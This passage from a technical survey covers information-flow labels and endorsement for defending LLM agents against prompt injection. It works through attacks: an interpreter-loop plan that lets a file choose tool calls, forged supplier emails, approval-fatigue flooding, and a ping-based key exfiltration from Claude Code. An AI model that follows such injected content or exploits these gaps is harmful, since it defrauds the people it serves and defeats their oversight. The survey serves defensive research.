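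    if step.action = "pay"    then pay(invoice_4411)
    if step.action = "hold"   then hold(invoice_4411)
    if step.action = "cancel" then cancel(order_4411)
```

The planner wrote every call before anyone opened the file, and every argument is trusted. Yet the file determines which actions run, how often and in what order. With k actions, a file with n instructions can produce kⁿ different sequences. AgentDojo's banking tests have 11 tools. With that many actions, a file with 10 instructions can produce about 26 billion sequences. The program is in effect an agent loop again, but the supplier's file selects each action instead of the planner.

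Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tests with its policy checks turned off. One task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote what they call an "interpreter loop", with an instruction for each tool, and injected commands succeeded in two trials. They had counted these attacks among the easy cases, where an attack needs tool calls that a plan for the user's task would never contain, but this plan contained a call for every tool. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

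The planner had found a way to do what the user asked, and nobody had deceived it. Foerster and colleagues describe tasks like this one, where untrusted data specifies the steps, as a fundamental limit of separating the planner from the data. They say the separation protects an agent only if the quarantined model has no control over what runs next. A planner can give it that control in a few lines of ordinary code, as the program above shows.

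SPA's check would catch the program, because everything inside the loop runs under the label U and paying requires T. But the planner can't fix the plan by rewriting it, since the user wants the file to determine the actions. The agent has to refuse the task unless someone with the authority to trust the file decides to do so.

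## Endorsement and the conditions on its use

Endorsement explicitly relabels untrusted data as trusted for a stated use. It lets the accounts agent act on the supplier's email about invoice 4411 while untrusted influence stays banned everywhere else. The counterpart for secrets is declassification, which deliberately releases them. For example, a login page has to reveal whether a password was right, which gives away a little about the password. An agent's designer may justify an endorsement by the narrow range of possible answers or by a person's approval, but the same formal rules apply in either case.

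### The typing rule

A checker normally allows the assignment x := e if the combined label of e and the program counter may flow to x. Askarov and Myers give a different condition for endorsement. For a trusted variable x, and leaving secrecy aside, the two conditions are:

- x := e requires ℓ(e) ⊔ pc ⊑ T
- x := endorse(e) requires pc ⊑ T

The second condition no longer includes the label of e but still includes the program-counter label. Trusted code can therefore endorse any value, as long as untrusted data did not influence the decision to endorse it. The operation returns the value of e unchanged and with the same confidentiality.

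Suppose the planner writes the following plan, including a cancellation that the user never requested:

```
answer  := quarantined("Have the goods shipped, yes or no?", email)
shipped := endorse(answer)
if shipped = "yes"
    then pay(invoice_4411)
    else cancel(order_4411)
```

The rule allows the endorsement because it comes before the branch, where the program-counter label is still T. The condition is now trusted, so both branches run under T, and both the payment and the cancellation pass the general check. Whoever approved the endorsement may have considered only the payment.

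The alternative is to leave the answer untrusted and endorse the decision to pay:

```
if answer = "yes"
    then endorse_control(pay(invoice_4411))
    else cancel(order_4411)
```

Here `endorse_control` stands for an operation that raises the program-counter label from U to T for a single call. The payment passes the check, but the cancellation still runs under U and fails. SPA rejects a plan if any call in it fails, so a similar system with this operation would reject the plan until somebody dealt with the cancellation. The email can influence the payment equally in both versions, but the versions differ in what else it can influence.

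The rule for `endorse` cannot produce the second version, because the program-counter label inside the branch is already U. Jif, a variant of Java with labels, has an operation that raises this label, but it applies to whole methods that outsiders may call.

### What unrestricted endorsement permits

A single line at the top of a program can switch off the protection:

```
email := endorse(email)
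```

After this line, the checker accepts a payment to any account named in the email, as well as a loop that pays the courier 300 times. We can still prove a kind of noninterference by treating each endorsed value as a trusted input. But the theorem only covers pairs of runs with identical emails, so it offers no protection against a forged one.

*Secure Web Applications via Automatic Partitioning* (Chong, Liu and colleagues) calls endorsement and declassification "inherently dangerous". Jif allows them only in code that the affected parties have marked as trusted. This stops an attacker from adding an endorsement to the program, but not from influencing one that trusted code performs.

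### Robustness

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic address that gap for secrets in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*. A program is robust if attackers control neither what information it releases nor whether it releases any. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) gives a one-line program that is not robust, p := u × s, where u is untrusted, s is secret and p is public. An attacker can make this program release all of s, rather than nothing about it, by setting u to 1 instead of 0.

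The definition compares four runs, which combine two secrets with two attacks:

for all secrets s₁, s₂ and attacks a, a′: if the program's public behavior under a is the same for s₁ and s₂, then its public behavior under a′ is also the same for s₁ and s₂

An attacker who interferes with a robust program learns no more than one who only watches. This definition of robustness allows for runs that never finish. Myers and colleagues enforce it by letting a program declassify a value only if both the value and the program-counter label are trusted.

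A rule that untrusted data may not determine what a program releases is too strict for some reasonable programs. In one example, a company sells information and lets the customer pick one of two secret reports. The customer's choice is untrusted, but the company doesn't care which report the customer picks, provided the customer pays. Similarly, in the game Battleship, the opponent has to choose which square of a secret board to reveal. The programmer can permit these releases by endorsing the customer's choice or the opponent's move.

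Myers and colleagues then weaken the guarantee to qualified robustness. They analyze the program as if every endorsement returned an arbitrary value, and compare the sets of runs that could result. This concedes to the attacker all influence that passes through an endorsed value, while still restricting influence by other routes. Consider this program, where everything in the email is untrusted:

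```
if email.urgent
    then release := endorse(email.request)
if release
    then publish(declassify(price_limit))
```

The email determines whether the endorsement happens, and therefore whether the company's price limit becomes public. The program violates qualified robustness, and the checker rejects it because the endorsement runs under an untrusted program-counter label.

The definition also accepts some programs that are plainly insecure. The following is adapted from an example by Myers and colleagues:

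```
n := endorse(email.number mod 2)
if n > 42
    then publish(declassify(price_limit))
if email.flag
    then publish(declassify(price_limit))
```

The first publication never happens, because n is always 0 or 1. But the analysis replaces n with an arbitrary value, so it treats the first publication as possible under every attack. The price limit then seems at risk whatever the attacker does, and this hides the second publication, which the email actually controls. The checker is stricter than the definition here and rejects the program, because the second `declassify` depends on an untrusted condition.

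For payments there is a more basic problem, which the checker does not catch:

```
account := endorse(email.account)
pay(account, 2400)
```

This program releases no secret, so it satisfies qualified robustness even though the email determines where the money goes. Robustness limits how attackers can influence the release of secrets, so protecting trusted actions requires a condition on those actions.

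### Attacker control and attacker impact

Askarov and Myers describe an attacker's influence by the set of attacks that have the same effect as the one the attacker chose. If this set contains every possible attack, the attacker has no influence. The smaller the set, the more the outcome depends on the attacker's choice.

Attacker control, which applies this idea to secrets, is the set of attacks that reveal the same information as the one that took place. Suppose the company's secret price limit is 7,000 euros, and a program publishes whether the supplier's offer is below it. If the supplier offers 5,000, the program publishes "yes", and the set shrinks to the offers below 7,000. If the program had already published the limit, the answer would reveal nothing new, and the set would not shrink. A definition of robustness based on attacker control therefore rejects a program that publishes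 the comparison first but accepts one that publishes the limit first, whereas earlier definitions could not distinguish the two.

Attacker impact applies the idea to trusted events, such as payments. After a sequence of trusted events t, the impact p(t) is the set of attacks that lead to exactly those events. Before the agent acts on invoice 4411, the set contains every possible email. After the agent pays, the set shrinks to the emails that lead to the answer "yes", which shows that the email influenced the payment.

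To allow for endorsement, Askarov and Myers leave some attacks out of the comparison. Let p→(t) be the attacks that lead to t and then to at least one more trusted event, and let Φ be those that produced a different value at an endorsement. For each next event t′, the program must satisfy:

p→(t) \ Φ ⊆ p(t·t′)

The condition excludes the attacks in Φ and requires all remaining attacks to lead to the same next event. If the agent endorses the answer "yes", Φ contains the emails that would have produced "no". The remaining emails all lead to the payment, so the program satisfies the condition.

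Moving the endorsement inside an untrusted branch changes the result:

```
if email.urgent
    then shipped := endorse(answer)
```

When the email isn't marked urgent, the run contains no endorsement, so Φ is empty and the comparison has to include urgent emails, for which the program assigns a value to the trusted variable `shipped`. The next trusted event therefore differs between attacks, and the program fails. Requiring a trusted program-counter label rules out this program before it runs.

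The condition still accepts the two-line program that pays whatever account is named in the email. This is because the condition uses the endorsed account number to determine exactly which attacks to ignore, and all the remaining attacks pay the same account. The condition makes explicit where untrusted data gains influence, but it does not determine whether that influence is acceptable.

### Checked endorsement

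Programs often endorse a value only after testing it. Askarov and Myers formalize this as checked endorsement, in which a variable counts as trusted only in the branch where the test succeeded:

```
claimed := email.amount
endorse(claimed) if claimed = invoice.amount
    then pay(invoice.payee, claimed)
    else hold("4411")
```

The checker examines the test as though `claimed` were trusted. Everything else in the test must actually be trusted, as the ledger's amount is here. If the program compared `claimed` with another field of the email, such as `email.total`, the checker would reject the comparison, because the supplier could make the two fields match.

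A test can protect a system when it compares untrusted data with something trusted. Askarov and Myers describe a service that must not release new data before a certain time. Each request includes a time, and a requester could get the data early by giving a future time. The service therefore endorses the requested time only if it is no later than the service's own clock. A requester can still ask for the data as of an earlier time, but cannot get new data before its release time.

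Both branches of a checked endorsement run under a trusted program-counter label, even the branch taken when the test fails. Askarov and Myers show why by translating the checked endorsement into ordinary endorsements. The program first endorses the test result, whether the test passed or failed, and then branches on it. It endorses each variable only in the successful branch. For n variables, this takes n + 1 endorsements, and the extra one, on the test result, lets untrusted data select the branch.

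Their password-update program stores a new password if the user supplies the old one correctly. Otherwise, it adds 1 to a trusted count of failures. A stranger can therefore raise another user's count by guessing wrong, and can lock that user out if the service locks accounts after several failures. The program still satisfies the condition because the programmer endorsed the guess.

Nor does the rule require the test to be relevant. A program may endorse the shipping answer if it is either "yes" or "no":

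```
endorse(answer) if answer = "yes" or answer = "no"
    then ...
```

This check rejects an injected paragraph but accepts a false "yes". Even a test that always succeeds would satisfy the formal condition, which ensures that attackers can influence the test only through the values being endorsed. The programmer has to make sure that the test establishes what the action depends on.

### Transparent endorsement

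Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, found a danger in endorsing data that is both secret and untrusted. Their main example is a password checker:

```
check_password(guess):
    g      := endorse(guess)
    result := (g = password)
    return declassify(result)
```

The password is secret and trusted. The programmer has labeled the guess secret and untrusted, which seems natural, since a correct guess is a password. The program must endorse the guess before declassifying a result that depends on it, and does so under a trusted program-counter label. All the rules for robustness accept the program.

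Another part of the program might, by mistake or through malice, call `check_password(password)`. The labels permit this because secret data may flow into a secret variable and trusted data into an untrusted one. The comparison would then succeed, and somebody who doesn't know the password would be logged in. The fault is in the endorsement, which treats the value as the attacker's own guess although the attacker could not have produced it.

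The remedy is to endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could also read it. Cecchetti and colleagues forbid programs to endorse opaque writes, meaning data that its supplier could have written but cannot read. In the password checker, the guess must therefore have a label that lets the guesser read it. The secret password cannot flow into data with that label, so the faulty call fails the check.

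The same flaw can spoil a sealed-bid auction. Alice submits a bid of 500 euros, which Bob can't read. Bob submits a bid that the system computes as Alice's bid plus 1, which he can't read either. If the auctioneer endorses Bob's bid, he wins with 501 euros without needing to know Alice's bid.

Suppose a supplier sends an accounts agent an email that reads "our price is the most you are willing to pay". A quarantined model receives the email and the company's secret price limit, and returns that limit, 7,000 euros, as the price. Robustness permits the agent to endorse this price under a trusted program-counter label, but transparent endorsement forbids it because the price depends on a secret the supplier can't read.

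With two levels of secrecy and two of trust, a program may endorse untrusted data that is public and declassify secret data that is trusted, but it may do neither with data that is both secret and untrusted (*An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference*, 2025). Cecchetti and colleagues apply the same limits to the program-counter label, so a secret also can't determine whether an endorsement takes place.

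They call the combination of robust declassification and transparent endorsement nonmalleable information flow. The name comes from encryption, where a scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into an encryption of a related message without reading either. With two secrets s₁ and s₂ and two attacks a₁ and a₂, the two requirements mirror each other:

- robust declassification: if changing the secret makes no public difference under a₁, it makes none under a₂
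- transparent endorsement: if changing the attack makes no trusted difference under s₁, it makes none under s₂

The full definition excludes attacks that fail only because the attacker is inept, such as offering the program two identical values to choose between. Because a program may both endorse and declassify, and one operation can affect later uses of the other, the definition compares the runs step by step and applies each requirement only where earlier operations of the other kind made no difference. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that every program their type system accepts satisfies the definition.

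Transparent endorsement makes no difference for invoice 4411. The supplier wrote the false shipping report and can read it, so the agent may still endorse it. The condition prevents attackers from exploiting secrets they can't see, but it doesn't prevent them from submitting false information.

The condition can also let a secret determine where untrusted data goes. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) gives the example of a program that copies an untrusted value into one trusted variable if a secret equals 1, and into a different one otherwise. Under the paper's interpretation of the condition, the program counts as transparent because the attacker influences something trusted in either case. The choice of variable would matter a good deal if one held a payment amount and the other a delivery note. The typing rule of Cecchetti and colleagues is stricter and would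 reject both copies, since they run under a secret program-counter label.

Researchers are still revising these definitions. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* argues that the original definition of robustness has not generalized well to programming languages. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) extends both requirements to an attacker's control over whether a program makes progress, which matters when an attacker wants to delay a payment.

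### Untrusted callers and trusted code

Web servers let untrusted data select trusted actions long before language-model agents did. A browser's request determines which function runs on the server, and that function changes trusted data. The user may be an attacker with a modified browser, so every such call starts under an untrusted program-counter label. A strict policy would forbid the function from changing trusted data.

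Swift, a system by Chong and colleagues, compiles programs written in an extended version of Jif into code for a server and a browser. Their example is a game in which the player has three chances to guess a number from 1 to 10. The browser calls a method named `makeGuess`, which compares the guess with the secret number and reduces a trusted count of the remaining tries. The method contains two endorsements:

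- an auto-endorse clause in its declaration treats the call as trusted even when it comes from the browser
- a checked endorsement in its body treats the guess as trusted if it is between 1 and 10

The auto-endorse clause endorses control, as `endorse_control` did for the invoice. The server can reduce the count in response to a click only because of this clause. By including it, the programmer accepts that the player determines when and how often the method runs.

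The method must then be safe whenever anyone calls it. `makeGuess` checks that some tries remain before it accepts a correct guess. Without this check, the labels would be the same and the compiler would still accept the program, but a player could keep calling the method until a guess succeeded. If a company's server had auto-endorsed methods for paying, holding and cancelling, a caller allowed to use all three could choose freely among them.

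### Calls that come back too early

Endorsing each call separately can also go wrong when one call interrupts another. Suppose suppliers may call this auto-endorsed method on the company's server:

```
request_payment(invoice):
    if invoice.open
        then transfer(invoice.payee, invoice.amount)
             notify(supplier)
             invoice.open := false
```

The method notifies the supplier's software of the payment before marking the invoice as paid. That software can respond by calling `request_payment` again. The invoice is still open, so the company pays another 2,400 euros, and the supplier can repeat this. The payee and amount are correct each time, and the programmer endorsed each call.

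Programmers call this reentrancy, and it has caused large losses in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money on a blockchain. *Compositional Security for Reentrant Applications* (Cecchetti, Yao and colleagues, 2021) works through an attack on Uniswap, an exchange for digital tokens. The exchange sets its prices so that the product of its holdings of two tokens, X and Y, stays constant. It starts with 6 of each, a product of 36. An attacker sells 6 X to the exchange, which correctly calculates that it owes 3 Y. The contract for token X then moves the 6 X and notifies the attacker, whose code immediately sells another 6 X.

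The exchange now holds 12 X but hasn't yet handed over the 3 Y, so it calculates a product of 72 and offers 2 Y for the second sale. If the first sale had finished, it would have offered 1 Y. The attacker ends up with 5 Y instead of 4, although both sales were permitted and the attacker delivered the X tokens. An audit found the weakness in January 2019, and attackers used it to steal $25 million worth of tokens in April 2020.

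According to Cecchetti, Yao and colleagues, in every reentrancy attack, trusted code calls untrusted code, which uses an endorsement to call back into trusted code before the first call has finished. Jif's auto-endorse methods allow this. The group's language, SeRIF, adds a lock. When a method endorses an outside call up to a certain level of trust, no further call can gain that level by endorsement until the method returns. The supplier's second call to `request_payment` would therefore fail, but the supplier could call again after the first call returned and would find the invoice closed.

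The lock has an exception for outside calls that are the last thing a method does. If `request_payment` marked the invoice as paid before notifying the supplier, a call made in response would have the same effect as a separate call made later. Some services need such calls. For example, Town Crier, which supplies outside data to smart contracts, lets a customer who has just received a stock price cancel requests for the same price from other sources. SeRIF's compiler enforces the lock where it can analyze all the code involved, and a run-time check covers calls to unknown code.

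Cecchetti, Yao and colleagues prove that this preserves every property of trusted data that holds when no reentrant calls occur. The guarantee doesn't cover properties that already fail without such calls. `request_payment` never checks whether the goods have shipped, so a supplier can call it once, before shipping anything, and collect the 2,400 euros without triggering the lock.

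## Ways of endorsing untrusted data in agents

The formal rules determine where a program may endorse untrusted data, but they don't give a reason to trust it. Designers of agents have offered three reasons: the data can take only a few values, a person has approved it, or the planner decided to rely on it before any outsider could influence that decision. Each could justify paying invoice 4411 based on the supplier's email, but can also let a false email through.

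### Answers with a fixed form

In FIDES, the planner can ask a quarantined model a question and specify the form of the answer, such as yes or no, one of several listed options, or free text. The software then restricts the model's output to text of that form, a technique called constrained decoding. Costa and colleagues add the form of the answer to its label. They order the forms, or types, by how much information each can carry:

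bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A full label pairs a security label ℓ with a type μ, and the join works on each part separately:

(ℓ₁, μ₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, μ₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, μ₁ ⊔ μ₂)

If we leave secrecy aside, a yes-or-no answer about the supplier's email gets the label (U, bool), and a free-text summary of the same email gets (U, string). A policy can express the exception for short answers by accepting (U, bool) for a payment and refusing (U, string).

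For this to work, trusted text must have the lowest type, however long it is. If the user's instruction had the label (T, string), joining it with the answer would give (U, string), and the policy would block the payment. Costa and colleagues give the user's and developer's messages the bottom label of the lattice by default, which avoids the problem. Trusted tool results, such as the ledger entry, would also need the bottom label.

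Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to deliver a prompt injection, and they are right that the email's author can't fit an instruction or an account number into the answer. They also suggest letting the quarantined model pick from a list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. The planner then performs the chosen task. With these three options, the email's author can convey at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits, but can use them to choose what the agent does next.

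The types also don't record how many untrusted values a context contains. The join of bool and bool is bool, so a context with 200 untrusted yes-or-no answers has the same label as a context with one. No choice of types can fix this, because in any lattice the join of a label with itself is that same label. Limiting the total requires a separate counter, as in *Trident*'s budgets.

Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the planner they tested because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so their results provide no evidence about how this exception performs.

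### Testing the answer against a list

Garby and colleagues object that an exception inside a policy is hard to audit. When such a policy lets a value through, nobody can tell from that run whether the value was a harmless exception or a real leak. Their language, LLMbda, makes each endorsement a visible command instead, and they show how to restrict it to a short list of values. In simpler notation, the restricted version for the shipping question looks like this:

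```
endorse_if_listed(value):
    copy := endorse(value)
    if copy = "yes" or copy = "no"
        then return copy
        else return value
```

The function endorses the value before testing it because a test on the original value would be a branch on untrusted data, and an endorsement inside that branch would have no effect. It tests a trusted copy and returns the copy only if it is on the list. Otherwise, it returns the original value with its untrusted label, and a payment tool that requires trusted data will reject it.

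The list has to be part of the program's text. If the program could build the list while it runs, n wouldn't be fixed and the limit of log₂ n bits wouldn't hold. Garby and colleagues also keep the unrestricted command out of code that a model generates, since the planner could otherwise skip the test. They haven't proved a formal limit on the information that gets through. An answer that isn't on the list also has an effect, so the exact number of outcomes is n + 1. For invoice 4411, a supplier could cause a payment, a hold or a refused call, which is about 1.6 bits instead of 1.

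One of their examples suits the method well. An agent sorts incoming email into a few categories and uses the category as the subject line of its reply. The tool that sends email accepts only a trusted subject, so the agent endorses the category. A hostile sender can then make the agent choose the wrong subject line from a fixed set, which is harmless. The shipping answer passes through the same function with the same limit on bits, but a wrong answer there can cost 2,400 euros.

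### What a count of bits measures

Suppose the agent handles 200 invoices like this one every month, each for 2,400 euros and with its own email. Every answer carries at most one bit, so the suppliers contribute at most 200 bits a month. If all of them lie, the company pays 480,000 euros for goods that haven't shipped.

Now suppose that a single distributor handles all 200 orders, and the agent asks only whether everything has shipped. One false answer releases the same 480,000 euros, even though the agent receives one bit instead of 200.

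Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, define measures that make it possible to say exactly what such counts leave out. Their measure of contamination is the amount of information that somebody who sees a program's trusted inputs and outputs learns about its untrusted inputs. Averaged over all runs, it is the conditional mutual information

C = I(U_in ; T_out | T_in)

where U_in and T_in are the untrusted and trusted inputs and T_out is the trusted output. They note that James Newsome and colleagues adapted the same quantity to measure what they call quantitative influence. Contamination mirrors the usual measure of leaked secrets, with "untrusted" in place of "secret" and "trusted" in place of "public".

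With n possible outcomes, the average contamination is at most log₂ n bits, and the actual figure depends on how likely each outcome is. If 95 percent of suppliers' emails report shipment, the average contamination per invoice is about 0.29 bits. For a single run, Clarkson and Schneider's formula gives about 0.07 bits if the agent pays and 4.3 bits if it holds the invoice. Payment is what a dishonest supplier wants, but it has the lower figure because it is the usual outcome. A monitor that raised an alarm at high contamination would flag an honest report of a delay but not a forged report of shipment.

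Total contamination over several runs can be less than the sum of each run's contamination. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a program runs twice on the same untrusted value. The first run reveals one bit of the value, and the second reveals that bit again plus a new one, so the total is two bits rather than three. Similarly, asking twice whether the same email reports a shipment yields at most one bit, while asking about 200 independent emails can yield 200. Summing over all answers gives a safe upper limit, but repeated questions can then use up an agent's budget without giving the supplier any more influence.

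Clarkson and Schneider state that contamination measures only how much untrusted information is in the output, not what anyone does with it. They define a separate measure, suppression, for how much information about the correct output is missing. It applies to the invoice if we treat the real state of the goods as a message that reaches the agent through the supplier. If the goods have shipped in half of all cases but the supplier always reports shipment, the agent always pays. Its payments then reveal nothing about the goods, so the full bit of information about them is missing. Contamination is zero because an input that never varies carries no information, so this measure detects no influence from a dishonest supplier who always tells the same lie.

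Suppression is closer to what the company cares about, but it also misses some errors. Clarkson and Schneider count an output as fully informative if a knowledgeable reader could recover the correct output from it, for example by reversing the order of its bits. An agent that paid whenever the goods had not shipped, and held the invoice whenever they had, would lose no information by this standard.

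The journal version, *Quantification of integrity* (2014), distinguishes suppression in a noisy channel from suppression by a faulty or manipulated program, and finds that neither has an interesting counterpart for secrets. *Automatically calculating quantitative integrity measures for imperative programs* (Chothia, Novakovic and Singh, 2015) extends an existing tool to calculate contamination and suppression for programs in a small language. Such a tool could check whether a plan stays within its limit in bits, but that limit would still not correspond to any amount in euros.

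The company can limit the loss directly by setting a cap in euros. If the agent may pay at most 10,000 euros a month based only on suppliers' emails, false emails can cost the company at most four payments of 2,400 euros a month, however many bits they carry. The agent would need a warehouse record or somebody's approval to pay the other 196 invoices.

### Approving a call or approving the data

Many agents already ask a person before they act. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code makes read-only tool calls by itself but asks the user to approve the others. An agent with labels can ask less often, because it needs approval only for calls that its policy would otherwise block.

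A user can approve either a call or data. Approving a call lets that one call run despite its label, much like `endorse_control` above. Approving data relabels it as trusted, so every later call that depends on it can run without further approval. In the paper's example, a harmless email contains a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a consequential call. The user needs to give only one approval if they endorse the email before the agent reads it. Otherwise, reading it makes the agent's context untrusted, and the user has to approve all ten calls.

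Endorsing the email takes fewer approvals because it gives the email more influence. A user who approves ten calls sees each action and its arguments just before it runs, while a user who endorses the email sees ten lines of text and has to predict what the agent will do with them. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the list, the endorsement covers that item too. The endorsement also covers the rest of the email. Once the user has endorsed the supplier's email so that the agent can check whether the goods have shipped, the whole email is in a trusted context, and any other sentence in it can also influence the agent's later payments.

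The paper's agent, Prudentia, has no corresponding option for secrets that would let a user release a piece of data once for all later uses. The paper's reason is that whether to release private data depends heavily on the situation, which approval of individual calls captures better. The same is true of trust, since a supplier's email may be good enough evidence for scheduling a delivery but not for paying 2,400 euros.

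### Planning to ask less often

Prudentia extends FIDES in three ways. It tells the planner which policy applies to each tool and what label the context currently has, so the planner can predict which calls will need approval. Before reading a hidden value, the planner is supposed to call a planning tool, where it explains why it needs the value and lists the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can then either ask the user to endorse the value or read it without endorsement, which makes the context untrusted.

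The second choice makes sense if no consequential call will follow. In one run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link that had come by email. Prudentia read the appointments and the email without endorsement and finished without asking the user anything. This is correct under its policy because displaying text isn't a consequential action. But the search had found two emails about the password, one of them from an address at a different domain, and the agent chose which link to show. The user would presumably click on it, so untrusted text in the context could have influenced a consequential action taken by the user instead of by a tool.

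The paper proposes two measures of how independently an agent works. Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that the policy would refuse without a person's approval. For n tasks with runs τ₁ to τₙ:

- the approval load is the sum of v(τᵢ) over all tasks that the agent completed
- TCR@k, the task completion rate with at most k approvals, is the share of all n tasks that the agent completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k

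TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes by itself. According to the paper, earlier studies used this figure to compare agents under strict policies with undefended agents that could act without limit, which makes the policies' drawbacks look larger than they are. If every agent must ask the user before a consequential call unless a label check shows the call is safe, labels reduce the user's work.

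The experiments used AgentDojo and four OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-5. With GPT-5, an agent without labels needed 52 approvals across the tasks it completed, and it completed 35.1 percent of all tasks without any. Adding label checks to the same agent reduced the approvals to 40.4 and raised the share of independently completed tasks to 43.4 percent. The next table compares FIDES with Prudentia, averaged over five repetitions:

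| Model | Approvals, FIDES | Approvals, Prudentia | Completed without approval, FIDES | Completed without approval, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed less than a fifth as many approvals as FIDES and completed about as many tasks overall (80 against 78.9 percent). The paper's finding that Prudentia needs fewer approvals than every alternative doesn't hold for GPT-4o, with which it needed three times as many as FIDES. GPT-4o is the only one of the four models tested that isn't a reasoning model, and the paper suggests that reasoning models cope better with hidden variables and label rules. Part of the gap may come from how approval load is measured, because it leaves out failed tasks and Prudentia completed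 more tasks than FIDES with GPT-4o (61.4 against 56.3 percent). But that can't explain why Prudentia also completed fewer tasks without any approval than FIDES did.

Planning adds to the computing cost. For GPT-4o, the paper estimates that a banking task costs about 0.4 cents with label checks alone, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia. These amounts are small compared with the cost of the time a person spends on an approval, and the paper does not try to reduce them.

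Prudentia also ran on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. It needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, whereas the agent without labels needed between 1 and 3.65 approvals per task on average. But the users' tasks consisted of posting a comment or voting for a post, neither of which depends on what anyone else has written. The result shows that labels can remove unnecessary approval requests, but not how well they work on tasks like invoice 4411, where the agent has to act on somebody else's text. On AgentDojo's data-dependent tasks, Prudentia reduced approvals by a factor of up to 2.5. In the remaining approvals, the user decides whether untrusted data may determine what the agent does.

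### What the person can judge

No people took part in these experiments. The paper counts the approvals a run would need and assumes that the user would grant them for harmless calls and refuse them for calls that result from an attack. The finding that no attack succeeded depends partly on this assumption. The paper itself warns of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start to approve them without reading them.

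*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats it as a general principle of security design that people misread permission prompts and systems have to allow for this. It analyzes eleven real attacks on agents and finds this weakness in two. Another attack shows that someone also has to decide which calls need a prompt. The programming agent Claude Code asked for approval of many shell commands that could send data to unknown servers, but not of `ping`, which tests whether a server responds. An injected instruction could make the agent read a secret key and ping a server name containing it, and looking up that name would send the key to the attacker.

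A confirmation prompt is harder to judge when an attack selects which trusted action runs than in other attacks. If an email has changed the payee, a careful user may notice an unfamiliar account number. For invoice 4411, the prompt would read "Pay invoice 4411, 2,400 euros, to the usual supplier?" and every detail in it would be correct. To judge the payment, the user needs to see the condition that led to it and the source that said the condition was met, for example "because an email from the supplier says that the goods have shipped". The paper on Prudentia recommends that prompts display labels and the origin of data, but leaves their design to future work.

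Even a good approval prompt helps only if the user has evidence besides the email. A clerk who can check the warehouse may catch a false report. If the clerk can only reread the email, the approval changes who is responsible for the payment but doesn't make it safer.

An attacker can't make Prudentia skip a prompt that its policy requires, because ordinary software checks the labels and triggers the prompt. But outsiders can still influence the number of prompts. If each parcel needs approval and the courier lists 300, the user gets 300 prompts, and the false entries may be among the last, when the user is tired. A single endorsement of the whole list avoids this fatigue, but that one decision then covers 3,600 euros instead of 12.

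### Exceptions written into the plan

A planner can also write endorsements into its plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. The agent that Garby and colleagues built in LLMbda works this way. It first practices on artificial data, as described above, and its final plan may contain `endorse` commands. The emails and files it reads later can't add more of these commands, because the plan is already complete.

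LLMbda's command takes a target label and a value. Every label has an integrity part and a secrecy part, and the result gets the label

pc ⊔ ⟨integrity of the target, secrecy of the value⟩

Endorsement leaves the value unchanged. If the program-counter label is trusted and public, endorsing a public, untrusted "yes" with a trusted target gives a trusted "yes". Endorsing a secret password with the same target leaves it secret, because the secrecy part of the label comes from the value, not the target. Under an untrusted program-counter label, the endorsement still runs, but its result stays untrusted. Askarov and Myers's typing rule would reject such a program, while LLMbda makes the endorsement ineffective and lets the program continue.

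This also deals with endorsements in code that a model writes after reading the supplier's email, because that code runs under the label U, where `endorse` has no effect. Garby and colleagues point out that this protection fails if a plan carelessly endorses the whole email before calling a model to write code based on it. The email then counts as trusted, so the code runs under a trusted label and its own endorsements work, which can let the attacker endorse more data.

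As a remedy, Garby and colleagues add a mark E, for "endorsed", to the label of every value that has been endorsed. A wrapper around the endorsement command stops the run if the value already carries the mark, and generated code can endorse values only through the wrapper. Code written based on an endorsed email also runs under the mark, so any value it tries to endorse carries the mark and the attempt fails. Because the mark never disappears, a tool can also distinguish data that was always trusted from data that somebody decided to trust. Garby and colleagues don't have a formal definition of what the wrapper guarantees.

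### Why endorsement can't release secrets

Garby and colleagues do prove that endorsement can't weaken confidentiality. Their theorem assumes an observer who can see public data of any integrity. If two runs differ only in their secrets, the distributions over what this observer sees are compatible, in the sense explained earlier, so to the observer the runs can differ only in whether they finish. This holds even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs, and no matter what the program endorses. They call the property insulated noninterference, because nothing that happens to integrity can affect secrecy.

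The rule for the endorsement command copies the secrecy part of the value's label and can only add to it, so a public observer can see the result only if the original value was already public. For such an observer, an endorsement is like any other step that follows the rules, so the proof for programs without endorsement still applies.

The theorem holds for any way of splitting labels into two independent parts. Swapping the parts gives a command that releases secrets but can't weaken integrity. If the integrity part has only one possible value, there is nothing to endorse, and the theorem becomes ordinary noninterference. If the secrecy part has only one possible value, the command can relabel anything, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

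When the supplier writes "our price is the most you are willing to pay", the quarantined model returns the company's secret limit of 7,000 euros as the price, and the plan endorses it. LLMbda allows this, although transparent endorsement would not. The price is now trusted but still secret, so the agent cannot confirm it to the supplier through a tool that refuses to send secret data to outsiders. The agent can still pay 7,000 euros if the payment tool checks only integrity. The theorem ensures that the price keeps its secret label, and the tool's author has to make the tool check for it.

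For invoice 4411 the theorem is beside the point, because no secret is involved.

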